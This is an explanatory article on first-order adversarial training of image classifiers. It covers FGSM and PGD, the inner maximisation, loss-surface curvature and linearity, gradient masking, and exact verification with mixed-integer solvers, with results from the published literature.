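# First-order adversarial training: how the inner maximisation behaves and what it explains

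## Adversarial examples and the two-level training problem

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool by training it on inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to raise the network's error. It was developed in response to a discovery about image classifiers that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for small changes that would raise its prediction error. They found such changes for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. They named these altered images adversarial examples.

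The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet about half still got the right label. The changes found by the search were roughly sixteen times smaller and left no digit correctly classified. Theorists are still working on why networks have this weakness, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

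### The perturbation budget

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A perturbation, written $\delta$, is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to the first. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the maximum size allowed for $\delta$. Mathematicians call a way of measuring this size a norm.

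Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The maximum norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. The Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same value of $\epsilon$ allows very different changes under the two norms. A maximum-norm budget of 8 lets all 3,072 numbers change by 8, which is a Euclidean distance of about 443. A Euclidean budget of 8 lets one number change by 8 if the others stay fixed, or all of them change by about 0.14. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, which turns the maximum-norm budget of 8 into 8/255, or about 0.031.

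In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) originally justified the maximum norm by the precision of digital images. These usually store 256 levels per value, so a sensible classifier should ignore any change smaller than one level. A budget of 8 levels far exceeds this limit and relies on the looser idea that people barely notice such changes. Researchers don't generally treat the maximum norm as a full account of what an attacker might do. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) state in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that robustness in this norm is not an end goal for security. The norm is a convenient test case, mostly because the allowed region is a simple box around the image.

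### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation problem inside the first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, which for a training set of $n$ examples reads:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x_j + \delta, y_j)$$

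Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th input, $y_j$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The sum divided by $n$ is the average over the training set, which estimates the average over all the data the network might be given. The condition under "max" keeps the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, and another norm can replace the maximum norm. $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

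The "max" is the inner maximisation, which holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for each example. The average of those losses is the robust loss, which the outer minimisation reduces by changing the weights. Huang, Xu and colleagues had already trained networks on an objective of this kind in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015), and Mądry and colleagues trace the general idea to the statistician Abraham Wald.

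A low enough robust loss on an image guarantees that no attack within the perturbation budget can succeed, whatever method it uses. If a network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss there is at least ln 2, about 0.69. An inner maximum of 0.5 therefore means that the network classifies every allowed perturbation of the image correctly. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum. If the highest loss a search algorithm finds is 0.5, it may have missed a point where the loss is 3.

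### FGSM and PGD

The usual search algorithms are first-order adversaries, meaning they use only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes this gradient, as it does the gradient with respect to the weights in ordinary training.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It treats the loss as a flat slope near $x$, so that a perturbation raises the loss by the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of $\delta$. In a box, each entry of $\delta$ is free of the others. The best choice is therefore to push every pixel value as far as the budget allows, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

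$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1. A network that made few mistakes on clean images misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. After training on a mixture of clean and FGSM inputs, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9% of images attacked with FGSM.

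Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used a version that starts at the clean image. Mądry and colleagues' version starts at a random point and runs as follows.

1. Add to each pixel value a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
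2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, with the weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back into the budget: return any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ away from the original to the edge of the box. Also keep every value between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.

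PGD-10 means ten rounds. As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Each step should use the gradient at the current point $x^t$, as Kurakin and colleagues write it. Mądry and colleagues print $x$ instead of $x^t$. Taken literally, their formula would move in the same direction at every step and add almost nothing to FGSM.

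For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps, on the 0 to 255 scale. A pixel value of 100 may then range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive for three steps, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the sign flips on the fourth step, it drops to 106. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so a value can cross most of the range, which is 16 wide, but not all of it.

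With these settings, each training iteration starts with a small batch of labelled images and runs seven PGD steps on each image with the weights frozen. The perturbed images then replace the clean ones for one ordinary training step, which updates the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Because the weights have changed, the old perturbations are out of date, and the search starts afresh for the next batch. Each iteration needs eight forward and backward passes through the network, where ordinary training needs one.

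### The linear case, where one step is exact

For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer that fits on one line. Let the score be $w \cdot x$, with the classifier answering +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The margin is $y(w \cdot x)$, which is positive exactly when the answer is right. Adding $\delta$ changes the margin by the sum of the terms $y w_i \delta_i$. Each term involves one coordinate only, and within the budget the lowest value it can take is $-\epsilon |w_i|$, at $\delta_i = -\epsilon \, y \, \text{sign}(w_i)$. So the worst perturbation lowers the margin by

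$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

FGSM finds this perturbation in one step. With the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, the gradient with respect to the input is $-y w$ times some positive number at every point in the box, and the sign of this gradient is the worst direction.

Take a linear classifier with $w = (2, -1)$, $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = +1$. The margin is 2 − 1 = 1. The absolute weights add up to 3, so the sign step lowers the margin by three times the budget, and the margin reaches zero at a budget of one third. With a budget of 0.2, the input moves to (0.8, 1.2) and the margin falls by 0.6 to 0.4, so the classifier is still right. With a budget of 0.4, the input moves to (0.6, 1.4), the margin is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, and the classifier is wrong.

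The same sum explains why random noise has so little effect. At a budget of 0.4, only one of the box's four corners, (0.6, 1.4), changes the prediction, and two of the other three raise the margin. An image has thousands of coordinates. If all the weights have the same size, the worst perturbation shifts the score in proportion to the number of coordinates, while random signs mostly cancel and shift it in proportion to the square root of that number. For a CIFAR-10 image, the worst perturbation shifts the score about 55 times as much as random signs do.

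Because the inner maximum has a formula, training also needs no search. One can put the formula into the loss and minimise the average of $\log(1 + \exp(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x)))$. (Goodfellow and colleagues print a version with the label multiplying the whole exponent, which is correct only for $y = +1$.) The $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ term resembles the usual penalty on large weights, but it sits inside the loss and its effect fades for examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin.

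### What a deep network loses

Gradient ascent works in the linear case because each component of the gradient has the same sign everywhere in the box. In a deep network, these signs change from place to place. Gradient ascent would still find the maximum if the loss were concave in the perturbation, a weaker condition than linearity, because every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum. However, the loss of a deep network is generally not concave in the perturbation.

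A made-up example with one coordinate and one ReLU (a common network unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise) shows how gradient ascent can miss the true maximum. Let the loss be $1 - \delta + \max(0, 4\delta - 1)$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. At the clean input, $\delta = 0$, the loss increases to the left, so ascent ends at $\delta = -1$ with a loss of 2. The true maximum is 3, at $\delta = 1$, on the other side of a dip. A uniformly random start has a three in eight chance of landing on that side, although nobody can calculate the chance this way in 3,072 dimensions. This is the argument for using random starts and trying several.

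Theory gives little assurance that the inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that finding it for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They instead used smooth units and penalised the attacker for distance. If the penalty is steep enough, its curvature outweighs that of the loss and the inner problem becomes concave, but this covers only small to moderate amounts of robustness. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) states that nothing guarantees PGD on an ordinary network will find the true worst case.

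The argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that deep networks are almost linear near each input also needs some care. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces, with more breaks along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The network is therefore not exactly linear between the two images, but neighbouring pieces may still have similar slopes, which might be all that a gradient method needs.

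### Robust accuracy, and the puzzle

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack has to be named because the number depends on it. Mądry and colleagues reported these figures in 2017 for one CIFAR-10 network, trained with the seven-step settings above and attacked with full access to its weights:

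| Attack | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | 45.8% |

Each accuracy figure measured under attack is an upper bound on the accuracy against the worst perturbations. A successful perturbation proves that the network fails on that image, but an attack can miss a perturbation that exists.

In the last two rows, nearly tripling the number of steps lowered the network's accuracy by only about four points, and the network trained against the seven-step search still got almost half its answers right under the stronger attack. This is surprising because the inner problem is intractable in general, and seven crude gradient steps would not be expected to come close to solving it. Mądry and colleagues suggested that the many local maxima in the box have similar loss values, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches.

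Gradient masking can also explain numbers like these. It occurs when gradients no longer lead the attack to adversarial examples that still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term for defences that leave the attacker without useful gradients, and showed that perturbations computed on a substitute model defeat such defences. Multiplying the weights of the linear classifier above by 1,000, from $w = (2, -1)$ to $(2000, -1000)$, masks its gradient. The classifier gives the same answers as before, and (0.6, 1.4) still fools it. But the margin at $x$ is now 1,000, so the computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero, and FGSM leaves $x$ unchanged.

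Gradient masking is common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Masking was still misleading people in 2024, when *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence's loss surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples.

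In adversarial training, the weights affect the search for adversarial examples as well as the loss. The measured inner maximum can therefore fall because the adversarial examples have gone or because the search has got worse at finding them, and the training loss looks the same in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues showed that training against a single-step adversary can make the search worse without removing the adversarial examples.

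The early evidence was better for training against PGD. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of masking, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones, or random sampling finding adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. They noted that Mądry and colleagues had run all of these checks on their defence, and their own attacks left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 47% accuracy, so they concluded that it probably does not depend on masking. However, the checks can miss some masking. Athalye and colleagues said that their list might not cover every kind, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against treating it as a conclusive test in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

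## Measurements of the loss surface the adversary climbs

Mądry and colleagues based their suggestion about similar local maxima on measurements of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each collection, they compared a normally trained network with one trained against PGD. They started PGD from many random points in the box around each image, then looked at where the runs ended and how high the loss was there.

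### Restarting the search

One experiment ran PGD 20 times per image and recorded the loss after every step. The loss rose similarly in each run and levelled off after a small number of steps. The 20 curves stayed fairly close together, especially on CIFAR-10.

They then took five images from each collection and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image until the loss stopped rising. For every image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. These losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks than for the normally trained ones. If the best of 100,000 runs reaches a loss only slightly higher than a typical run, one run per image is nearly as good for training as many.

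Mądry and colleagues also measured the distances and angles between the end points, to check whether the runs had reached similar losses by ending at the same point. The distances were close to those expected between two random points in the box, which is about 362 in Euclidean distance for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The angles were close to 90 degrees, as they are for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. A single image therefore has many adversarial perturbations with little in common.

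Along the straight line between two of these maxima, the loss followed a convex curve, highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle. Everywhere on the line, it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The dip is direct evidence that the inner problem is not concave on real networks, because a concave function's value at the midpoint is at least the average of its values at the ends. *MoCo-EA* (2026) describes a search for curved paths between perturbations, bending the line so that the loss stays high at several points along it.

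More recent evidence for many separate maxima is weaker than it looks. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports 1,000 runs per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The search used no gradients, but raised one randomly chosen pixel value at a time and kept each change that did not lower the objective. Different runs ended at different perturbations, which the paper presents as proof of many local optima. But a search that stops after a fixed number of random changes can end in different places even on a surface with a single peak.

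The starting point can still decide whether an attack succeeds, because even closely clustered losses can fall on both sides of the point where the prediction changes. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network classified 93.2% of the test images correctly after one 40-step PGD run per image. When they ran the attack 20 times per image and counted any success against the network, accuracy fell to 90.4%. So the first run failed and a later one succeeded for almost 3% of the images.

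Restarts have had mixed effects in later work too. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that extra steps or restarts lowered robust accuracy only slightly on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers larger and newer kinds of model, including vision transformers and CLIP, which matches images with captions, and reports that three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate on all the datasets tested. Neither result shows how tightly the losses cluster, because a success rate records only whether each run crossed the boundary.

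The levelling-off is easier to reproduce. Durgule (*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026) recorded PGD runs on 3,000 images for each of three small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and the loss stopped rising within 20 steps. Durgule also argues that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but the evidence compares losses at a perturbation budget of 0.1 with accuracies at a budget of 0.2. Two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at 0.1 (0.388 and 0.440) and very different robust accuracies at 0.2 (8.35% and 68.24%). At 0.1 their robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses are expected.

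### The "universal" first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached about the same loss from each restart, so they conjectured that no other method restricted to the gradients of the loss would find a much better maximum. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD would also withstand every first-order adversary. They called PGD "universal" in this sense.

They compared this with cryptography, which usually guarantees security only against attackers with realistic computing time. Their version instead limits which optimisation methods the attacker can use. They accepted that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find them, because so many restarts had failed to find any.

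The argument is weakest where it generalises from one algorithm to all first-order algorithms. The restarts varied PGD's starting point but kept its update rule and loss function. Qin, Martens and colleagues changed both in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). Their strongest attack runs a separate search for each wrong class, maximising that class's score minus the correct class's score. It also replaces PGD's sign step with Adam, an optimiser that scales its steps using a running record of past gradients.

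This attack is still first-order. It reduced accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 network to 44.5%, compared with 48.9% for a 20-step sign attack. On Qin and colleagues' own adversarially trained network, the figures were 48.8% and 56.8%. These results count against the conjecture as a claim about robust accuracy, which is what matters to anyone relying on the network. They don't strictly refute the conjecture, because an attack can change the prediction without reaching a higher cross-entropy than PGD does. The gap of four to eight points is small compared with the collapse of the masked defences, but it isn't negligible.

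### Local linearity

Qin and colleagues also measured how closely the loss follows a flat slope inside the box. At the clean input $x$, the gradient defines a tangent, which predicts a loss of $L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)$ after a perturbation $\delta$. (The weights and the label are fixed here, so the notation leaves them out.) Their local linearity measure is the largest error of this prediction anywhere in the box:

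$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

A small $\gamma$ means a nearly linear loss. The made-up loss from the previous section, $1 - \delta + \max(0, 4\delta - 1)$, has the tangent $1 - \delta$ at the clean input. The tangent matches the loss exactly up to $\delta = 0.25$, after which the error grows to 3 at $\delta = 1$. So $\gamma$ is 3 for a budget of 1 and zero for a budget of 0.25. With the smaller budget, a single gradient step finds the maximum.

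The measure also limits how far FGSM can fall short of the maximum loss in the box. The tangent is highest at the FGSM point and differs from the loss by at most $\gamma$ anywhere in the box. In the worst case, the loss is $\gamma$ below the tangent at the FGSM point and $\gamma$ above it at the true maximum, so the shortfall is at most $2\gamma$.

Qin and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 five times with a budget of 8/255, changing only the number of PGD steps in the inner maximisation. They tracked $\gamma$ on the training images and then tested each network with their strongest attack.

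| PGD steps in training | Typical size of $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

The values of $\gamma$ are only order-of-magnitude figures, but they show a very clear break between two and four steps. With $\gamma$ near 0.1, even one step comes within about 0.2 of the highest loss, which is small compared with 0.69, the loss below which the prediction must be correct. With $\gamma$ near 10, the bound is useless. Training with one or two steps had caused gradient masking, making the loss surface so jagged that the short search failed. Beyond four steps, quadrupling the number of steps raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

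To test whether linearity helps cause robustness, Qin and colleagues penalised $\gamma$ directly. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with two search steps on the ordinary loss plus this penalty kept 44.5% robust accuracy, while two-step adversarial training again ended at zero. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a 152-layer network, they added a second penalty, on the size of the slope. With two search steps, the network reached 47.0% accuracy under attack after 7 hours of training, compared with 39.7% after 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 steps.

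In 2024, Rocamora and colleagues proposed ELLE, a related measure that takes less computation. *SORA* (2026) describes ELLE as picking two random points in the box and a third on the line between them, then checking whether the loss at the third is the matching weighted average of the losses at the other two. This takes three forward passes. Random points may miss the bends that matter to an attacker, because a ReLU network has more breaks along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

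A small $\gamma$ seems hard to reconcile with Mądry and colleagues' finding that the maxima lie at nearly right angles, because on an exactly linear surface every sufficiently long PGD run would end in the same corner of the box. The two findings may not conflict, since Mądry and colleagues don't say whether they measured the angles on normally or adversarially trained networks. Both could also hold for one network if most pixel values hardly affect its loss. The signs of their gradients could then flip from place to place, and PGD could leave those pixels at almost any value in the box without weakening the attack much. Durgule's measurements also suggest that gradients can change direction considerably on a robust network. On the network trained with a budget of 0.2, the cosine between successive gradients averaged only 0.198 at the start of the attack (1 would mean the same direction).

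### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how sharply the surface bends. The usual tool is the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. For a ReLU network the exact second derivatives are misleading, because each linear piece is flat and all the bending happens at the breaks between pieces. They therefore compared gradients at two points a finite distance $h$ apart:

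$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)}{h}$$

Here $z$ is the direction of interest. The formula captures changes in slope between neighbouring pieces, and these changes determine whether a gradient at one point is still useful at another.

One experiment measured the curvature of the loss around 100 test images in normally trained 18-layer networks, before and after training them on adversarial examples for another 10 or 20 passes through the data. Before the extra training, the loss curved strongly in a few directions and little in the rest. Afterwards, the curvature was far smaller. The experiment compared the same networks before and after, so differences between separately trained networks can't explain the change.

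The flatter surface made simple attacks almost as effective as elaborate ones. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20, a gap of about 38 points. After the extra training, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20, a gap of about four points.

The remaining curvature was also more closely aligned with the gradient, which suits gradient ascent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the absolute cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature. It averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, while two random directions would give about 0.02. If the two directions coincide exactly, a step along the gradient changes the gradient's size but not its direction, so the surface can curve considerably without misdirecting the search.

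Curvature affects the network's robustness as well as the attacker's search. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 to change the prediction and the slope along the gradient is 1. With no curvature, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1. With an upward curvature of 4, the loss rises by $r + 2r^2$ over a distance $r$, so a length of 0.5 is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on this length, assuming the loss is quadratic near the image. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, found a high correlation between the loss under attack and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

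Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Against PGD-20 with a budget of 8, their larger network reached 41.4% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one. The smaller network reached 36.3%, compared with 43.7%. They concluded that reduced curvature drives the robustness rather than being a by-product. Their results support this for most of the effect, but the remaining gap of four to seven points could have other causes. They suggested higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

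Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the decision boundary, the set of points where the correct class and another class tie. They searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, then sampled random directions between these. The boundary was mostly close in the sampled directions too, and its distance from the image grew smoothly as they added directions, so adversarial examples fill large continuous regions. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it, as the older work on the loss suggests. Large regions are easier for a search to hit than scattered pockets, but they did not measure how high the loss climbs inside these regions. None of these newer works repeats the 100,000-restart experiment on a larger model.

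### What restarts cannot show

Restarts sample only the points that gradient ascent reaches. If the path to a much higher maximum begins in a tiny part of the box, random starts will almost never land there. In 3,072 dimensions, even a region that covers 99% of the range of every pixel value fills only about four parts in 100 trillion of the box's volume.

A narrow cluster of losses doesn't show that the maximum is near, either. Suppose that an image's loss is the average of 3,072 copies of the made-up loss above, one for each pixel value, with each $\delta$ between −1 and 1. PGD treats each coordinate separately, and each ends at a loss of 3 with probability 3/8 and at 2 otherwise. The average is near 2.375 in every run, with a standard deviation of about 0.009, and the best of 100,000 runs would reach only about 2.41, while the true maximum is 3.

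This surface would also pass Mądry and colleagues' other checks reasonably well. Pairs of end points lie about 86 degrees apart, and the loss between them follows a convex curve. In a real network the pixel values interact, and there is no particular reason to think its loss behaves like this surface. But we can't distinguish the two cases from the histograms alone.

The measurements of local linearity don't rule out a hidden peak. A small enough $\gamma$ would, because a peak far above the tangent would make $\gamma$ large. But Qin and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ with 50 steps of gradient ascent, which could miss the same peak, so their values are lower bounds. Ruling out a higher maximum requires an argument that doesn't depend on where gradient ascent ends, such as exact verification of a small network or a proof for networks with random weights.

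## Checks against exact solutions and stronger attacks

For a small enough network, a solver can determine whether any allowed perturbation changes the prediction, without following gradients. Comparing its results with PGD's shows how often PGD fails to find such a perturbation when one exists. Solvers take too long on larger networks, so researchers run stronger attacks instead and measure how far accuracy falls.

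### How a solver finds the exact answer

Exact methods rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. If we fix which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero), the network becomes a linear function, and its worst perturbation is easy to find. But the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every ReLU.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Let $v$ be the input to a ReLU, somewhere between a negative bound $l$ and a positive bound $u$. Let $a$ be 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Four constraints then force the output $y$ to equal $\max(0, v)$:

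$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge v, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le v - l(1-a)$$

The made-up loss from the earlier sections is $1 - \delta + \max(0, 4\delta - 1)$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The ReLU's input runs from −5 to 3. With $a = 0$, the constraints set $y$ to zero and keep $\delta$ at or below 0.25, so the highest loss is 2, at $\delta = -1$. With $a = 1$, the loss is $3\delta$, which peaks at 3 when $\delta = 1$. The solver returns the larger of the two maxima, 3, whereas gradient ascent from the clean input stops at 2.

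A real network has too many patterns to try one by one. The solver therefore starts by letting every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. This looser problem is an ordinary linear program, and it never underestimates what the attacker can achieve. If the prediction still cannot change, the image is safe. Otherwise the solver fixes one $a$ at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the test in each case. It can drop a whole group of patterns once the test shows that none of them changes the prediction.

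Many ReLUs need no such variable. With a budget of 0.25, the input to the ReLU above runs from −2 to 0, so that ReLU stays off throughout the box. In one PGD-trained MNIST network with 400 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that only about 55 per image could switch within a budget of 0.1. Their solver took an average of 3.7 seconds per image and settled all 10,000 test images.

The solver checks whether a wrong class can outscore the correct one. It doesn't compute the highest cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is a nonlinear function of the scores and can't be expressed in a linear program. The comparison therefore counts the images on which PGD misses an existing adversarial example, but doesn't measure how far PGD's loss falls short of the maximum.

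### How much PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues solved five MNIST cases completely. The last column below is calculated from their figures and excludes images the network misclassified without an attack.

| Training method | Budget | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
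| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

On the PGD-trained network, PGD missed 71 vulnerable images out of 10,000. The certified networks were trained without PGD, by lowering a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. On those networks the gap grew to almost ten points at larger budgets, but we can't infer from this whether it would also grow on a PGD-trained network.

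The solver could not determine the exact error of a larger PGD-trained network with 4,804 ReLUs. PGD found an error of 4.10% and the solver raised this to 4.21%, but the solver reached its 20-minute limit on so many images that the true error could be as high as 7.21%. PGD therefore missed between about 3% and 43% of the vulnerable images. Solving a certified network with the same layout took about a fortieth of the time per image, because far fewer of its ReLUs could switch between active and inactive.

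Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD on the certified networks with one random start per image, and the images it missed were mostly those whose nearest adversarial example lay just inside the budget. Ascent probably reaches such an example only from small regions of the box, so a random start is likely to miss those regions. Tjeng and colleagues warned that a network could look robust to PGD if training pushed its adversarial examples out to just inside the budget. Adversarial training may encourage this, since an adversarial example that PGD misses adds nothing to the training loss.

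Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a solver called Reluplex to check whether an adversarial example existed within a given distance of an image. They repeatedly halved the range of possible distances until they knew the smallest one to within 0.001. They then compared it with the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient method that looks for the smallest perturbation leading to a chosen wrong label. Like PGD, this attack can get stuck in local optima.

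The test used a network with three layers of 24 hidden units and a copy trained against PGD. It covered ten MNIST images, with each of the nine wrong labels as a target. In the maximum-norm cases that the solver finished, the smallest adversarial perturbation was on average 11.6% smaller than the one the attack found, on both the normal and the PGD-trained network. Adversarial training therefore hadn't made this network noticeably harder for the attack to search, which is evidence against gradient masking.

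Some of the attack's failures were much larger than the averages suggest. In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, because the gradient had at first led away from it. A small step in the right direction was then enough for the gradient search to find it, but random steps didn't help much. This is direct evidence that random restarts can keep missing a better solution. Carlini and colleagues took their results as support for the conjecture that first-order attacks are universal. The averages do support it, but only for ten images and a network with fewer than 100 hidden units.

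### More steps and more starts

Mądry and colleagues tested their larger MNIST network, trained with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 0.3, against attacks of increasing strength.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% under the 40-step attack with one start to 89.3% under the strongest attack. The fall on CIFAR-10 was about as large, from 50.0% with seven steps to 45.8% with 20. But the MNIST fall is a much larger share of the total accuracy lost to the stronger attack. The strongest MNIST attack lowered accuracy by 9.5 points from its clean level and the weaker one lowered it by 5.6, so the weaker attack missed at least two fifths of the vulnerable images. On CIFAR-10, the seven-step attack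 missed at least a tenth.

Mądry and colleagues also attacked each network with perturbations computed on a separately trained copy. These should do less damage than perturbations computed on the network itself, unless its gradients are masked. On CIFAR-10, seven-step PGD on the copy left 64.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for the same attack computed on the network itself, so the network passed this check. A 30-step attack with a loss based on the gap between class scores left 46.8%, close to the 45.8% from 20-step PGD.

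### The defences that failed in 2018

The seven defences that Athalye and colleagues found to rely on masked gradients hid them in different ways. Some processed the input with a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding or image compression. Others randomly dropped neurons or resized and padded the image, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Two cleaned up the image with a generative model, and gradients vanished or exploded when computed through that long process.

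Athalye and colleagues recovered usable gradients by replacing the step that obstructed them with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over many random draws. Under the resulting attacks, four of the seven defences had 0% accuracy, and the other three had 5%, 9% and 55%.

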